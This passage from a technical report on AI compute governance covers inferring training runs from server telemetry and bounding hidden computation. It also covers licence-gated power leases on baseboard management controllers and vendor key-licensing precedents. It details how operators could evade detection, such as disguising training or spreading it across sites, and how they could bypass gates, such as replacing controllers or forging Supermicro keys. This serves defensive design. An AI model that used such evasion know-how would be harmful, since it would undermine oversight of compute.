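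The method also needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and with one-second averages it fell to 32%. A client that polls a BMC every 30 or 60 seconds cannot detect the cycle. An agent on the BMC could read the sensors faster, but this would help only if the GPU supplies fresh values with little averaging. OpenBMC leaves the averaging interval at the GPU's default, so a developer would have to measure that default on each GPU model.

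*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) addresses cases where neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. It infers how busy a GPU is from changes in timing and memory delays. The measurements involve computation on the GPU itself, so a BMC could at most pass on the results.

| Study | Data | Readings | What the classifier separated | Result | What a BMC could supply |
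| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weiss and colleagues | 3,430 training jobs on V100s | Seven kinds, about nine times a second | 26 neural networks | Above 95% accuracy | Power and temperature |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Nine kinds, once a second | Training from everything else | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | Power and temperature |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings from one H200 | Current only, 10 million times a second | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy | Nothing at a useful speed |
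| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | Power only, at least twice a second | Training from inference | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms | Power, if the readings are fast enough |

None of the four used readings from a BMC, and only the last two relied on a single quantity that a BMC also reports. None tested minute-by-minute power from many servers over several days, which is the evidence a BMC is best placed to collect. A cloud provider could test this with records it may already have.

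### False alarms

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power. Two groups have since published rates, but neither measured false alarms at a working data centre. In June, Rahman and Tajdari reported a rate of 3.06%, using utilisation and memory readings as well as power. In October, Kimpson and colleagues gave a rate for power alone, but they chose the threshold to produce 1% false alarms on their own simulated inference.

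The false-positive rate could be much higher at a site with other kinds of work. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that have a regular cycle but train nothing, including an ordinary program loop, a power controller and inference requests arriving at fixed intervals. They gave three different classifiers several features of each power trace, and each classifier flagged each load as training at least 97% of the time. One load carried out a full training calculation and then discarded the result, so no power measurement could distinguish it from training.

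Even a good classifier will produce mostly false alarms if undeclared training is rare. Suppose a relying party watches the 1,250 servers from the earlier example for eight days, which makes 10,000 server-days. Throughout that time, 25 of the servers are secretly training, which accounts for 200 server-days. Assume the classifier catches 95% of training and correctly clears 95% of everything else:

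- True alarms: 200 × 95% = 190
- False alarms: 9,800 × 5% = 490
- Share of alarms that are right: 190 ÷ 680 = 28%

Detecting every case of training would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 66%, so a relying party should generally reduce false alarms first.

The published error rates can't be used directly in this calculation because they apply to 30-second windows, not whole days. A day contains 2,880 of these windows. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, one compliant server would trigger about 88 false alarms a day if the agent reported each window separately.

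The agent should combine evidence from many windows before it raises an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues convert each window's score into a number that measures the evidence for training, multiply these numbers together through the day, and raise an alarm when the product passes a limit. They set the limit for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days. The calculation assumes that mistakes in different windows are unrelated, but at a real site, a simulation job with a regular cycle could cause the same mistake all week.

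Comparing alarms across servers helps identify random errors. Alarms from the 25 secret servers would probably start and stop together, whereas random errors would be scattered across all 1,250. A scientific job on 25 servers would produce the same pattern as secret training, so the relying party would still need to ask what the job was and check the answer.

### From readings to an upper limit on computation

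The simplest limit on computation needs no power readings at all. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. For a server with eight of them running for 30 days, the maximum is:

8 × 989 × 10¹² × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Training never reaches this peak because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 12,200 server-months, such as 12,200 servers for one month or about 4,100 for three. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until its repeal in January 2025. The 1,250-server site would need almost ten months to reach that threshold, but it could pass the EU AI Act's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about one month.

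The 40% figure is an assumption, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency for a given workload and cluster as an open problem. The figure is reasonable for estimating how many servers a run needs, but an upper bound on hidden work should assume full peak throughput. It should also allow for 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, giving about 4 × 10²² operations per server-month.

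Energy readings can lower the limit when a GPU is partly idle, but converting energy into a number of operations is imprecise because the energy per operation varies so much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured this variation on Nvidia A100s. They treat power as the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, plus an overhead for everything else.

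The measured energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold difference. Number format mattered most, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of almost two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

Suppose an A100 averages 160 watts over a day. Its overhead could be as low as 60 watts, which leaves 100 watts for computation. In a separate test of the extra energy that hidden work adds, the lowest cost was about 0.51 picojoules per operation. The most the GPU could have done is then:

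100 watts ÷ 0.51 picojoules × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is 31% of the 8-bit work an A100 could do in a day at peak speed, so the reading rules out more than two-thirds of the possible computation. A high power reading would rule out none of it, because by the same arithmetic 8-bit work at peak speed needs only about 320 watts above the overhead, which a busy A100 can draw.

A harder problem arises when the operator has declared some work and the relying party wants to know how much more could be hidden behind it. Kimpson and colleagues derive two limits, both measured against what the machine could do if it spent the whole period on work in the declared number format. Let *h* be the share of that capacity taken up by declared work. For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the hidden amount can't exceed either of these:

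- **Energy:** 2.14*h* + 0.26. The first part is there because the declared work could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, and hidden work can use up the difference. The second part comes from uncertainty about the overhead.
- **Time:** 2 × (1 − *h*). Hidden work can run only in the time that declared work leaves free, but 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

Declaring more work provides more cover for hidden work but leaves less time to run it. The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where both equal about 1.16. So in the worst case, a relying party with only a power reading and a checked declaration can't rule out hidden work of up to about 1.16 times the machine's normal capacity.

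This is an upper bound, and the researchers don't claim that any real schedule reaches it. The most they hid in practice, without raising energy use above what honest work could explain, was 0.41. They measured only one GPU model and could not control its clock speed, so a determined operator might find operations that use less energy than theirs.

If the relying party can re-run the declared work on its own similar hardware and knows the original GPU's clock speed, the ceiling drops to about 0.34. If the hidden work must also resemble the layers of a real language model, it drops to 0.07. Re-running the work without knowing the clock speed leaves the ceiling at around 1.

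A BMC could help because it reports voltage on some GPUs. Voltage strongly affects the energy per operation, and a meter on the power cable can't measure it. However, the reading would come from equipment the operator controls.

### What disguise costs

An operator who knows about the monitoring can change how the training runs to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, including slowing the GPU down, mixing training with inference and imitating other programs. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads missed some of these completely, but after training on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

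A relying party can't assume it has seen every disguise in advance, so the more realistic test leaves one family of disguises out of the classifier's training. Average accuracy was then 92%, but the worst result was 43%, for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model and was spread thinly through a lot of inference. The researchers designed that disguise with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, which is a good reason for a relying party to keep its own classifier secret. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguises that spread the work over several GPUs.

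These results depend on the readings not being falsified. Rahman and Tajdari say that if the operator controls the hardware, monitoring requires counters protected from tampering, signed data and proof that the software is genuine.

Some disguises also leave evidence that doesn't show up in GPU readings. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's total power with a metered plug and subtracted the GPU's power. The rest of the machine drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts during several of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. Many BMCs report power for the whole server, so an agent could look for the same increase.

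Disguising a training run usually slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four methods and found that they reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A run that normally takes 12,200 server-months would need about 17,000 at the lower figure and 39,000 at the higher. The operator would have to explain the extra GPU-hours, so hiding the pattern makes the run easier to notice in other records.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise training in a data centre. Only large variations in the amount of work per iteration hid training from their tracking method very often. The strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, and 13% of runs disguised this way escaped detection over a full day of monitoring. This disguise did not slow the computation, but it did slow learning. In a test with a very small language model, the disguised run needed 93% more computation to reach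 the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

An operator could also install batteries or other energy storage to smooth out cycles in power draw before they reach an outside meter. Storage outside the server wouldn't affect a BMC's GPU readings.

If a developer splits a training run across sites or cloud providers, each set of records covers only part of it. Divided equally among ten sites over three months, the 10²⁶ run needs only about 410 servers at each site, and no single set of BMC records would show power and utilisation rising and falling together across sites. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that authorities could still detect such a run if each provider reliably classified the work on its own GPUs. The providers would also have to share their results. Ansari notes that classification becomes less accurate when training is spread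 across providers.

Splitting training across sites also creates a problem for the developer, because connections between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. The developer can accept longer waits or have the sites exchange results less often. If it abandons the shared cycle altogether, the training is no longer the kind that Kimpson and colleagues set out to detect. The GPUs would still have to run for about as many hours, though. A large number of unexplained GPU-hours is therefore probably better evidence than a classifier's result for any one server when a relying party faces a determined operator.

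## Making power-on and reset depend on a licence

Monitoring can reveal a forbidden training run but doesn't stop it. To stop one, a relying party could make each server's power depend on a signed lease that the issuer has to keep renewing. The BMC already switches the host on and off, so an agent running there would mainly need to add a check before each power change.

### How a BMC controls power

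Most power commands reach the BMC through Redfish or IPMI. In Redfish, a client sends a reset request that specifies the type of reset. The hosting provider Selectel lists eight types, including switching the server on, restarting it and shutting it down. A graceful shutdown signals the operating system to close its programs first. A forced shutdown skips this step, and DMTF's *ComputerSystem.v1_28_0*, the Redfish definition of a server, compares it to holding down the power button for four seconds.

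IPMI's chassis control command offers similar choices. Intel's specification reserves the power-down option for emergencies because the operating system cannot shut down cleanly. An optional alternative triggers an orderly shutdown by making the server appear to be overheating.

A server can also start without a command. When mains power returns after a cut, the server stays off, switches on or returns to its previous state, depending on a stored policy. An administrator with power-management privileges can change this policy, as *Set Power Restore Policy* (2025) shows for openUBMC, another BMC firmware. The host's own clock can also wake the server, which IPMI lists as a restart cause.

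According to OpenBMC's *Named GPIOs*, the BMC controls the main power supplies indirectly, by changing the signal on one wire to a separate chip, the power sequencer. The sequencer turns the supplies on or off and sends back a "power good" signal when they are all on. Because the sequencer does the switching, the BMC can block a start only if the manufacturer has wired the board to allow it. Making power-on depend on a licence therefore requires a board whose hardware blocks every power-on request until the BMC approves it.

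The front-panel button is a weak point on some boards. OpenBMC's power-control program for x86 servers relies on a hardware passthrough in the AST2500. OpenBMC's documentation explains that the chip passes button presses straight through by default, and the BMC's software takes over the line only when it needs to. A licence gate on such a board would have to disable the passthrough as soon as the BMC starts, or anyone could start an unlicensed server by pressing the button. IPMI's command for disabling front-panel buttons wouldn't help, because it covers power-off, reset, standby and diagnostics, but not power-on. openUBMC's *Set Front Panel Button Enables* (2025) lists the same four options for current firmware.

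The best place for the licence check is the last step before the BMC signals the sequencer, where it covers commands, the power-restore policy and the power button. It should apply to resets too, since a hard reset restarts the host without cutting its power. In October 2024, a developer at Ampere Computing added a similar check to OpenBMC's state manager, which now refuses power-on while a firmware update is in progress. There is an older precedent in blade servers, which share a chassis. IBM and Intel's *BladeServer Base Specifications* (2009) has a section on "chassis power permissions".

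### Requesting and checking a lease

A lease could work as follows:

1. The agent on the BMC generates a fresh random number and starts a timer. It sends the number to the issuer in a signed request, with the server's identity and a list of its GPUs.
2. The issuer, which may be the relying party or an organisation acting for it, checks the server against its register.
3. If the server qualifies, the issuer signs a lease containing the random number, the server's identity, the current time and an expiry date.
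4. The BMC checks the signature and confirms that the lease names this server and contains the number it sent. It also rejects any lease signed with a key that the issuer has revoked.
5. The BMC checks the expiry date against a trustworthy clock or counter.
6. If every check passes, the BMC permits power-on and reset. Otherwise the host stays off while the BMC, on standby power, keeps requesting a lease.

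The random number prevents reuse, as it does in SPDM, and the server's identity stops an operator from copying one lease to 1,250 servers. The issuer's public key must be in the signed part of the firmware, because an operator who could replace the key could sign its own leases.

An operator could use a lease past its expiry by turning back the BMC's clock, so a counter that only moves forward is safer. The BMC would take the current time from the signed lease and add the time counted since it sent the request. If it counted from the lease's arrival instead, an operator could hold the lease back for a month and then deliver it as if it were new.

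If the BMC discards its lease when it loses power, every server at the site needs a new one after a power cut. If it keeps the lease in flash, an operator might restore an older copy of the flash contents. On boards with a TPM, the BMC could detect the older copy by storing a number with each lease and checking it against a TPM counter that can only increase. Unplugging a server would still pause the lease's countdown, but the operator gains little because an unplugged server can't compute.

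Cancelling a lease early is harder than refusing to renew it, because the operator can block the issuer's revocation notice. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. A server could therefore keep running for up to a full lease period after the issuer decides to stop it.

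*Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences has authority in any such scheme. A thief with the key could license any server, and if the issuer lost every copy of it, all the servers would eventually stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends keeping the keys in dedicated security hardware, with encrypted backups in several places. It also suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

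### Licences that the GPU checks itself

Most published designs put the licence check in the AI chip, an approach called offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a version that needs only a firmware update. Each licence is for one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under seven days at 1.7 GHz.

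When the chip starts, it looks for a stored licence with its own ID, the regulator's signature and a licence number higher than any it has used before. It records that number and counts down the cycles the licence allows as it runs. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it finds another licence. If the operator switches the chip off, it loses the rest of the current licence.

The chip needs to record used licences in memory that an attacker can't rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, which a chip can blow but not restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. At one fuse per licence, weekly licences would use about 260 in five years. A chip without suitable memory could instead send a request containing random data each time it starts, much like the BMC protocol above. An operator could also stockpile numbered licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue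 more only after getting proof that the chip has used its old ones.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary secure boot and protection against reinstalling older firmware. Two years later, Ansari still found no working prototype.

Petrie's 2025 design builds the licence check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks each control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and each starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. The design needs new chips, which take years to develop, and replacing the old ones would take longer.

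| Design | Where the check runs | What the licence limits | What happens at expiry | Works on existing hardware? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMC lease | One controller per server | Time | The server shuts down | Yes, with new BMC firmware and suitable wiring |
| Petrie's firmware licence | Each GPU's firmware | Clock cycles | The GPU halts | Possibly, with new GPU firmware |
| Petrie's embedded off-switch | Thousands of circuits in each chip | Operations | The circuits block essential work | No |
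| FlexHEG operating licence | A secure processor beside the AI chip | Time or particular actions | The processor blocks the work or allows only a basic set | Possibly, as a retrofit |

The main weakness of the BMC version is that it controls the server and not the GPUs. An operator could move the GPUs to a server with an ordinary BMC and run them without a lease, whereas a GPU that checks its own licence is restricted in any server. A BMC lease also can't limit the amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers, neither of which a BMC can reliably count. But a BMC lease doesn't need the chip designer's cooperation, and one check covers every GPU in the server, regardless of manufacturer.

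### When a lease expires on a running server

A gate that acts only at start-up does nothing to a server that never restarts. Training can run for months, so an operator could obtain one lease, start the servers and ignore the issuer from then on. The agent therefore has to shut down a running server when its lease expires.

| Response | Can the operator ignore it? | Effect on a running job |
| --- | --- | --- |
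| Warning | Yes | None |
| Orderly shutdown | Yes, because the host's operating system has to carry it out | The job can save a checkpoint first |
| Immediate power-off | Not without bypassing the gate | The job loses everything since its last checkpoint, and some files may be damaged |

An immediate power-off can waste a lot of computing work even if it affects only one server. Suppose a training job uses all 1,250 servers and saves a checkpoint every hour. If one server shuts off without warning, the whole job has to return to the last checkpoint and loses half an hour of work on average. Across 10,000 GPUs, that is 5,000 GPU-hours, plus the time it takes to restart.

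The agent could use all three responses in turn. It might start sending warnings halfway through the lease, request an orderly shutdown when it expires, and cut the power 15 minutes later if the host is still on. It should then check that the server is off. OpenBMC's *Chassis Status* lists the sequencer's power-good signal separately from the power state, so the agent could check that signal instead of assuming that its command worked.

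Redfish defines a watchdog timer that can power a server down when it runs out. It is meant to detect a host that has stopped responding, so software on the host normally keeps resetting the timer. A lease needs a separate timer that only a valid new lease can extend.

### How often an honest operator would lose a server

Suppose the 1,250 servers have weekly leases and each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing. The chance that every renewal succeeds in a given week is:

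0.999¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29

A job that uses all the servers therefore has a 71% chance of losing at least one of them in a week. Shorter leases increase this risk. If the servers renewed daily with the same failure rate per renewal, the chance of a week without a lockout would be about 1 in 6,000.

Retries solve most of the problem if the failures are brief and unrelated, such as lost network packets. A broken cable or a failed BMC port will block every retry until someone repairs it. A grace period, during which the server keeps running on an expired lease, gives technicians time to make the repair. The last two rows of this table assume that a tenth of failures are lasting faults, and the last row also assumes that technicians fix 95% of those in time.

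| Arrangement | Chance that a server loses its lease | Chance of losing at least one server in a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 0.1% | 71% |
| Two attempts, with unrelated failures | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Many attempts, with some lasting faults | 0.01% | 12% |
| Many attempts and a grace period | 0.0005% | 0.6% |

An outage at the issuer is a larger danger because all renewals and retries fail until it ends. Suppose each server requests its next lease halfway through its current seven-day lease, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. When the outage begins, the servers have between 3.5 and 7 days left. The first servers would shut down after 3.5 days, and all 1,250 would be off after seven. A three-day grace period would move those points to 6.5 and 10 days.

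Shutting down one server for a day loses 192 GPU-hours if the job can restart without it, while shutting down all of them loses 240,000. If one issuer served a whole country, an outage there could shut down every licensed site within days of each other, which would make the issuer an attractive target for sabotage. If BMCs discard their leases when they lose mains power, a site that has a power cut during an issuer outage can't restart until the issuer recovers.

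Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications. It also suggests using emergency channels such as satellite links, or carrying requests and licences on storage devices. A backup issuer with its own network and copy of the keys would also help.

### Failing open or failing closed

If the BMC can't get an answer from the issuer, a gate that fails open lets the server run, and one that fails closed keeps it off. Failing open protects honest operators from outages, but a dishonest operator could defeat the gate by disconnecting the BMC from the issuer. The agent must also treat a missing answer at least as strictly as a refusal, because the operator can discard a refusal before it reaches the BMC.

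A gate meant for dishonest operators has to fail closed eventually, but any grace period before it does gives them as much extra time as it gives honest operators. With weekly leases and three days' grace, a server could run for up to ten days after the issuer decides to stop it, or about 11% of a three-month training run.

An expired licence could limit what hardware can do without shutting it down completely. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which GPUs drop to 1% of their normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest always letting chips run in small clusters or on approved workloads. A BMC can't recognise an approved workload, but it might be able to limit a server's power instead of cutting it.

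Having several issuers also changes the balance. Petrie and colleagues consider licences signed by any one of a group of governments, by a majority or by all of them. Suppose there are three issuers, each unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons:

| Signatures needed | Share of the time when no server can renew | Who can stop a server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 0.0001% | Only all three together |
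| Any two | 0.03% | Any two |
| All three | 3% | Any one |

Requiring two of the three signatures is probably the best compromise for a treaty. If one were enough, a state would need only one friendly issuer to keep its servers running. If all three were required, any one government could shut down another's data centres.

The other relying parties have different needs. A chip seller would probably let servers fail open and investigate missed renewals itself. An export-control authority is better placed to make servers fail closed, and even leases lasting a month or more would make smuggling much less worthwhile. A cloud provider has little use for leases because it can already switch off its own machines.

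### Ways around the gate

Someone who opened the case could replace the BMC, start the server without the BMC's approval, or move the GPUs elsewhere. Replacing a BMC on a removable card might take 15 minutes. At that rate, 1,250 servers would take about 310 hours, and the labour would cost little compared with the value of their 10,000 GPUs. Petrie (2024) suggests tamper-evident packaging and unannounced inspections, which would at least make tampering riskier.

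An operator could also get around the gate without opening the case, by installing firmware that lacks it, giving false information in lease applications, or pressuring the issuer's staff. Any emergency override for outages could also be misused, so the issuer should control it and record each use.

A relying party could look for servers that run without a lease. IPMI can record whether a server last started because of a command, a button press or the return of mains power, although BMCs don't have to distinguish all of these. The agent could compare that record with its leases, but someone who had replaced the firmware could falsify both. Readings from an electricity meter outside the server are harder to falsify. If a rack with no valid leases draws tens of kilowatts, someone has probably bypassed the gate.

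struct (2024), a blogger critical of such mechanisms, argues that adversaries will find and exploit any flaw in a system that enforces export controls, so the system has to be nearly perfect. Petrie's 2024 paper sets a lower standard, which is mainly to prevent attacks that are cheap to repeat on thousands of chips. A BMC gate may fail even that test, because a firmware bypass that works on one server would probably work on every server of the same model.

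## Feature licences on HPE, Dell and Supermicro controllers as a precedent

BMC vendors already sell licence keys for extra management functions. The customer enters a key on the BMC, and the firmware checks it and unlocks the functions. These licences are the closest commercial precedent for a lease, although a server without a key still computes normally.

### How HPE and Dell license their controllers

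HPE includes iLO Standard with every server and sells one paid licence, iLO Advanced, which replaced several older ones. Dell's current controller, iDRAC10, has three licence tiers, down from four on iDRAC9.

The Dell prices below come from Dell's *OpenManage Portfolio Software Licensing Guide* (2026) and apply to licences bought with a new server. Upgrading later costs a little more. The iLO prices are list prices from Corporate Armor, a reseller.

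| Controller and tier | Price per server | Main functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iLO Standard | Included | Health monitoring, power control, Redfish |
| iLO Advanced | $399 with one year's support, $469 with three | Adds the full graphical remote console, directory logins and power capping |
| iDRAC10 Core | Included | Inventory, basic monitoring, firmware updates |
| iDRAC10 Enterprise | $1,394 | Adds a remote console, virtual disks, and power and thermal control |
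| iDRAC10 Datacenter | $1,785 | Adds telemetry, GPU telemetry and advanced power management |

An administrator installs an iLO licence key by typing it into the BMC's web page and accepting HPE's terms. A new key replaces any existing one, according to HPE's iLO 7 user guide (2025).

A paid iLO licence never expires. The one or three years in its name refer to support and updates. HPE also offers a 90-day trial, so iLO can presumably already enforce a time limit.

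HPE requires one licence per server and forbids transfers between servers, but the same key can cover many servers. HPE's *Volume Licensing Program (AKA Program) Request Form* offers a "single master key" to a company, department or branch that commits to at least 100 licences. According to the iLO 5 manual, a key for one type of server won't work on another. HPE seems to rely more on the contract than on the BMC to stop customers from using a master key on more servers than they have licensed.

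Dell ties each iDRAC licence to a generation of server, and importing it on a different generation fails. The Dell License Manager program manages licences and reports each server's feature level. A lease issuer would need similar software to find servers with missing or outdated leases.

### Telemetry that needs a paid tier

An agent that polls a BMC from outside can read only what the server's licence unlocks. On iDRAC10, every licence tier includes the device inventory, but telemetry, GPU telemetry and monitoring of individual GPU sensors all require the Datacenter licence. Datacenter is the default on Dell's XE servers, the line that includes its eight-GPU machines, so large Dell AI clusters probably have it already. Other Dell servers with GPUs would need a paid upgrade. At the after-sale price of $1,911 per server, upgrading 1,250 servers would cost about $2.4 million.

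HPE's requirements are less clear. Basic health monitoring and remote power control are free, but power capping needs a licence. Performance monitoring on iLO 5 needs one too, according to an HPE advisory that BugZero reposted. HPE lists GPU monitoring and streaming telemetry under iLO 6's standard features, but warns in its Redfish documentation that some features may need iLO Advanced.

Paying for a licence doesn't guarantee the feature either. ServeTheHome upgraded a small HPE server after reading on its BMC that the upgrade would enable power capping, but then found that the server didn't support it. Tests of each server model should therefore use the licence that operators will have.

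Some evidence about a server's components also requires a licence. Dell's Secured Component Verification checks the components against a certificate that Dell signs in the factory and that lists their unique IDs. A governance register could use this certificate as its reference list. Dell includes the feature in its Enterprise and Datacenter licences and charges $99 for it on Core.

A relying party could make the necessary feature tier a condition of sale or of an export licence. It should also record each server's tier, since missing GPU readings may only mean that the operator bought a cheaper tier. A vendor that writes the agent could give it access to the telemetry on every tier.

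### Supermicro's shared secret

Supermicro's out-of-band licence allows an administrator to update the host's boot firmware (BIOS) through the BMC. This mattered in 2018, when Supermicro released BIOS updates for Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor vulnerabilities. The update files were free, but nearly every way of installing them required a licence.

Kleissner (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Supermicro IPMI*, reports a quote of €25 for one key, with delivery in about two weeks. Kleissner objected to paying to fix a known flaw in a new product and instead spent one night working out how to generate keys. The generated keys worked on motherboards from 2013 to 2018.

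Supermicro tied each key to one BMC, so a key copied from another server wouldn't have worked. Its mistake was to use the same secret for both creating and checking keys on every board. The BMC needed the secret to check a key, so Supermicro included it in firmware that anyone could download. Anyone who found it could make keys for all the boards. Other people then turned the finding into simple tools, so later users needed no particular skill.

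Supermicro has since moved to digitally signed keys. Most boards from the 12th generation accept only these, according to zsrv's *supermicro-product-key*, which describes the key formats for each generation of motherboard. Their firmware contains a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so reading the firmware no longer helps anyone forge a key.

Older boards still use the old format, and Supermicro's *Software License Key Activation Usage* still explains how to enter those keys. Supermicro could perhaps replace the check with a firmware update, but it would have to reissue the keys it has already sold. Reissuing would be easier for a lease issuer because its leases expire anyway. Getting the update installed would be harder, since an operator who benefits from a broken check has no reason to fix it.

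The same kind of error persists elsewhere in BMC firmware. In 2026, Moore found more secrets shared across a vendor's products. Signatures also don't help if the owner can change the firmware that checks them.

### Resold and shared keys

People trade iLO keys. ServeTheHome bought a working iLO Advanced key on eBay. In a copy of one resale listing, *HPE iLO Advanced (Digital license code only)*, the seller claims to offer genuine lifetime keys, each with its own code. The seller also accuses cheaper competitors of selling trial or fake keys, and predicts that HPE's servers will eventually block those keys. This is a sales pitch, so it isn't good evidence that fake keys are common or that HPE blocks any.

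HPE's master keys would be particularly easy to share, because one key is meant to work on many servers. Dell's generation check at least prevents someone from moving a licence from an old server to one of a newer generation.

A vendor loses a few hundred dollars when someone shares a licence key, but a lease that operators could share would be useless. Naming the server in the lease prevents sharing only if the operator can't copy the server's identity. A network address is a poor identity because it isn't secret and software can often change it.

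### Intel On Demand

Intel tried putting a feature lock in the processor itself. Intel On Demand, which began as Software Defined Silicon, covered certain 4th and 5th generation Xeon server processors. The accelerators in these chips, circuits that speed up particular tasks, stayed inactive until the customer paid. Customers could buy a one-time activation, done either in the factory or after purchase, or pay for metered use.

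On one generation of Supermicro boards, the BMC could activate the Intel licences. The same arrangement could suit an AI chip that checks its own licence. The BMC would request and deliver licences while the host was off, and the chip would enforce them. An operator who tampered with the BMC could therefore interrupt deliveries but couldn't unlock the chip.

Intel's On Demand "never gained mass traction", according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative*, partly because the largest cloud companies saw little sense in paying again for silicon they had already bought. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes the programme as quietly discontinued. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that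 the newer Xeon 6 and 600-series processors lack the feature. According to TechRadar, an earlier Intel scheme that sold an activation code for extra cache on a single processor model also ended quickly after hostile reviews.

Intel On Demand failed because too few customers wanted it, so we can learn little from it about whether a lock in the processor would withstand a determined owner. Its failure does suggest that chip companies won't adopt governance locks for commercial reasons. If only one company's chips had such a lock, customers would have a reason to buy from a competitor, so a regulator would probably have to require the lock on every comparable chip.

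### What a governance lease would need

Commercial licensing shows that vendors can issue keys in bulk, let administrators install them remotely and support customers who lose them. A relying party could reuse many of these processes. The comparison is weaker on security, because feature licences protect much less.

| | Feature licence today | Governance lease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it applies to | One BMC's network address, a type or generation of server, or a whole company | One device with a protected cryptographic identity |
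| How long it lasts | Usually permanent | Days or weeks |
| If the check fails | Extra management functions stay locked | The host stays off |
| Value at stake per server | From €25 to about $1,900 | About $240,000 in GPUs |

The last figure assumes eight GPUs at $30,000 each, a total of $240,000, which is roughly 600 times the price of an iLO Advanced licence. An operator who forged iLO keys for 1,250 servers would save about $500,000 at list prices but would risk losing the vendor's repair support. A smuggler has no vendor support to lose, and a state could afford to hire a team for years. Kleissner broke Supermicro's scheme in one night with only €25 at stake, so vendors' experience with ordinary customers is no guide to how long a lease check would last.

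**Per-device signed leases** are the easiest of the missing pieces to add. Supermicro already signs its newer keys and ties them to a particular BMC. HPE can give a server a permanent identity in the factory if the customer orders one, and currently promotes this for logging servers in to protected networks. HPE has also built a tamper-resistant security block into the iLO 7 chip, though as of December 2025 it had not yet obtained the security certification it sought. A lease could name a factory identity, and the BMC could prove that it holds the matching private key.

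Revocation would be a bigger change. HPE's paid licences are permanent, so the company has no regular opportunity to withdraw one. A lease needs both a signature and an expiry date. Supermicro's older format has a field for an expiry date, and zsrv reproduces a 2018 key for a 120-day support service. The two examples of the newer signed format include a creation date but no expiry date.

The issuer would also need to provide much better support. A customer who waits two weeks for an iLO key goes without a remote console, but a server on a weekly lease would shut down if its renewal took that long. Supermicro now promises to email out-of-band keys within an hour of confirming payment, but it also warns of limited service at the end of each quarter and tells customers to plan ahead. An issuer could close for this kind of maintenance only if its leases and grace periods outlasted the closure.

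Resistance to the server's owner has no real commercial precedent on BMCs. HPE, Dell and Supermicro can tolerate some forged or shared keys as long as most customers pay, but a treaty inspector might not be able to tolerate even one site with a working bypass. The lease check would therefore have to resist an owner with physical access, the vendor's public firmware files and enough money to study the hardware and firmware, and a check that runs entirely in BMC firmware can't be more secure than that firmware.

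Security updates should not depend on the licence. Supermicro's charge for remote BIOS updates gave an ordinary customer a reason to break Supermicro's licence keys, and it made patching harder for everyone who didn't pay. If an expired lease also blocked firmware updates, honest operators could be left with servers they couldn't run or repair. The BMC should keep accepting signed security fixes while the host is off, including fixes to the lease check.

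## Flaws that have given attackers control of BMCs

How much a BMC flaw matters to a governance agent depends on what access the attacker needs. Attackers can exploit some flaws from anywhere on the network, while others require control of the host or an account with limited rights. Most published flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10. People normally read the score as a measure of danger to the operator. A regulator also has to worry about flaws that the operator could use against the agent, and some of those have modest scores.

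### From the network

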